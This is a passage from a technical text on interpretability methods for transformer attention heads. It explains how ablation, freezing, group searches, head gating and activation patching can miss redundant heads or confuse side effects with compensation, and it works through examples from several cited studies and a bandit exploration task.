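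Freezing can't reveal every kind of redundancy. Suppose A and B both signal at all times, and a later component adds 4 points if it receives either signal. Ablating A changes nothing because B still signals, and freezing the later component just holds its output fixed. Freezing also blocks the routes by which a component normally acts through later ones, so a head that counts pulls for a later head would appear useless. The frozen network is also an unnatural mixture, because its later components behave as though A were still there. The experimenter should therefore report the ordinary ablation alongside the frozen one.

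### Searching for groups

Searching for groups of heads can uncover redundancy without testing every combination. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of GPT-2 small using only the model's weights. Two heads were strongly connected if one wrote to the residual stream in directions that the other read from. One of the five groups had 30 heads, including all five that earlier tests identify as induction heads.

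Wang then tested copying on a block of random tokens repeated once, measuring the gain from copying as the drop in the model's loss between the first block and the second. Fixing all 30 heads at their average activity removed 94.7% of this gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Wang reports that the result held in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, although in the larger ones the group could include more than half of a layer's heads.

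Wang concludes that the other 25 heads contain redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. This is plausible, but some of them may instead supply the induction heads with information, or copy a little by themselves. Ablating only the 25 would fill in the missing cell of the two-by-two table. Defining the groups by weights alone is still useful for studying exploration, because the experimenter can't have picked the heads for their effects on the bonus or the noise.

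Searches guided by behaviour are more flexible but harder to interpret. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of heads whose removal made a model tell a story like a person with a particular language disorder, such as Broca's aphasia (broken, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). The search ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, then ablated more and more of them until a classifier recognised the disorder. Finally, it restored every head it could without losing the effect.

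In models where the search found both disorders, a median of 54% of the smaller group's heads were also in the larger group. The total overlap was three times what chance would produce. The effects of removing individual heads had already suggested this overlap, because when removing a head made the story more like one disorder, it usually made it more like the other too. A search for the sources of the bonus and the noise could likewise find two overlapping groups. Ablating the shared heads alone, and then each group's remaining heads alone, would show which of them affect β and which affect τ.

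The groups were also fragile. For a median of 83% of a group's heads, restoring just that head while the model read the prompt removed the disorder. Some dependence on single heads was expected, because the search had already discarded every head it could do without. However, 80% of the resulting answers were garbled in ways that no patient's speech is, and only 13% resembled healthy speech, so losing the target behaviour does not show that the normal one has returned. The disorders also barely carried over to other prompts. The classifier recognised the intended type in 1 of 184 answers, although the models' language was still damaged. This is a strong reason to test any group found by search on held-out games.

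### Heads whose role depends on the others

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, searched over all the heads at once by scaling each head's output with a gate between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates to make the model predict correct answers as well as possible, once with a slight pressure to open every gate and once with a slight pressure to close every gate. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays open in both runs, interfering if its gate stays closed in both, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

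Across ten repetitions of the procedure on four Llama models, most heads did not keep the same role. Across the three tasks, 84.0% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one run. On a test of syntax, 68% to 73% of heads facilitated in at least one run, but at most 1.5% did so in all ten. Roles were steadier in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads facilitated in every run.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads, A or B, is enough for the bonus, the pressure to close gates will close the gate on one of them, and small differences between runs can determine which. A would then be facilitating and B irrelevant in some runs, and the reverse in others. Each run gives a set of heads that is enough for the task, but the set may be quite different from run to run.

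The label "interfering" also depends on what the experimenter measures. A head that subtracts 2 points from the bonus interferes with information seeking, but the same head may help the model earn more in a game with one choice left, where new information has no use.

Nam and colleagues also fitted gates to disable one ability while preserving another. The two abilities were learning a task from examples in the prompt and following a written instruction, and they tested the gates on a task left out of the fitting. When that task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy without the gates was 98% with either examples or instructions. Gates meant to disable instruction following cut accuracy to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. Gates meant to disable learning from examples cut it to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. An experimenter could use the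 same method to remove the information slope while preserving the payout slope.

### Comparing ablation with patching

Ablation and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same heads. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with several steps. By patching between programs in different languages, they found 122 heads that carry information about which step comes next. They then stopped all the other heads in layer 20 and later from reading the description of that step. The 122 heads, about 7% of those in the affected layers, were enough for the model to still largely carry out the step.

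The researchers then did the reverse, forcing the 122 heads to attend only to the first token and leaving the others alone. The model still performed the next step about as well as before, and performance dropped sharply only when the researchers restricted a broader set of 250 heads in the same way. The 122 heads are therefore sufficient but not necessary, as in the first row of the two-head table. Someone who had restricted only the 122 might have concluded that they had no role in the next step.

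*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves in general that noising can miss components when any one input is enough, and denoising can miss them when all the inputs are needed. With two heads, each experiment also checks the other, because ablating B in the intact run and patching A into a run where neither head signals both leave only A active. If the two runs give different bonuses, a third component is probably involved, or the replacement values are causing side effects.

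A small 2026 experiment with Qwen1.5-1.8B shows how easily such side effects can be mistaken for redundancy. The prompt listed four fruits and then repeated three of them, and the model had to name the fourth. Changing one of the repeated fruits changed the answer from mango to orange. Patching the attention output of layer 12 from the mango prompt into the orange prompt restored 79.9% of the difference between them. Two heads restored 17.2% each when patched separately and 74.8% when patched together, which would be expected if both are needed.

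Zeroing the attention output of layer 12 left the model with 92.6% of its preference for the right answer on the clean mango prompt, but eliminated its preference on the orange prompt, which served as the corrupted run. One interpretation is that other layers can compensate for the loss on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one.

Another explanation is possible because both prompts are ordinary questions with a correct answer. The table gives the logit of mango minus the logit of orange.

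| | Mango prompt | Orange prompt | Difference between prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9.35 | −10.72 | 20.07 | −0.69 |
| Attention in layer 12 set to zero | 8.66 | 0.08 | 8.58 | 4.37 |

The ablation removed 57% of the difference between the prompts, so the layer matters for telling them apart. It also shifted the average by about 5 towards mango, which hid most of the loss on the mango prompt and exaggerated it on the orange one. Zero ablation often causes such shifts. Other layers may still have compensated for some of the loss, but the contrast between the two runs is not good evidence that they did. Mean ablation over many pairs of prompts would distinguish compensation from a shift in the average.

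The same mistake is possible in a bandit task. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the less familiar machine are 1.0 with six choices left and 0.2 with one, and zeroing a head changes them to 0.9 and −0.7. This doubles the difference between the games, from 0.8 to 1.6, and lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.1, even though the head would appear to matter only in the one-choice game. A side preference could account for the lower average if the less familiar machine was always listed first.
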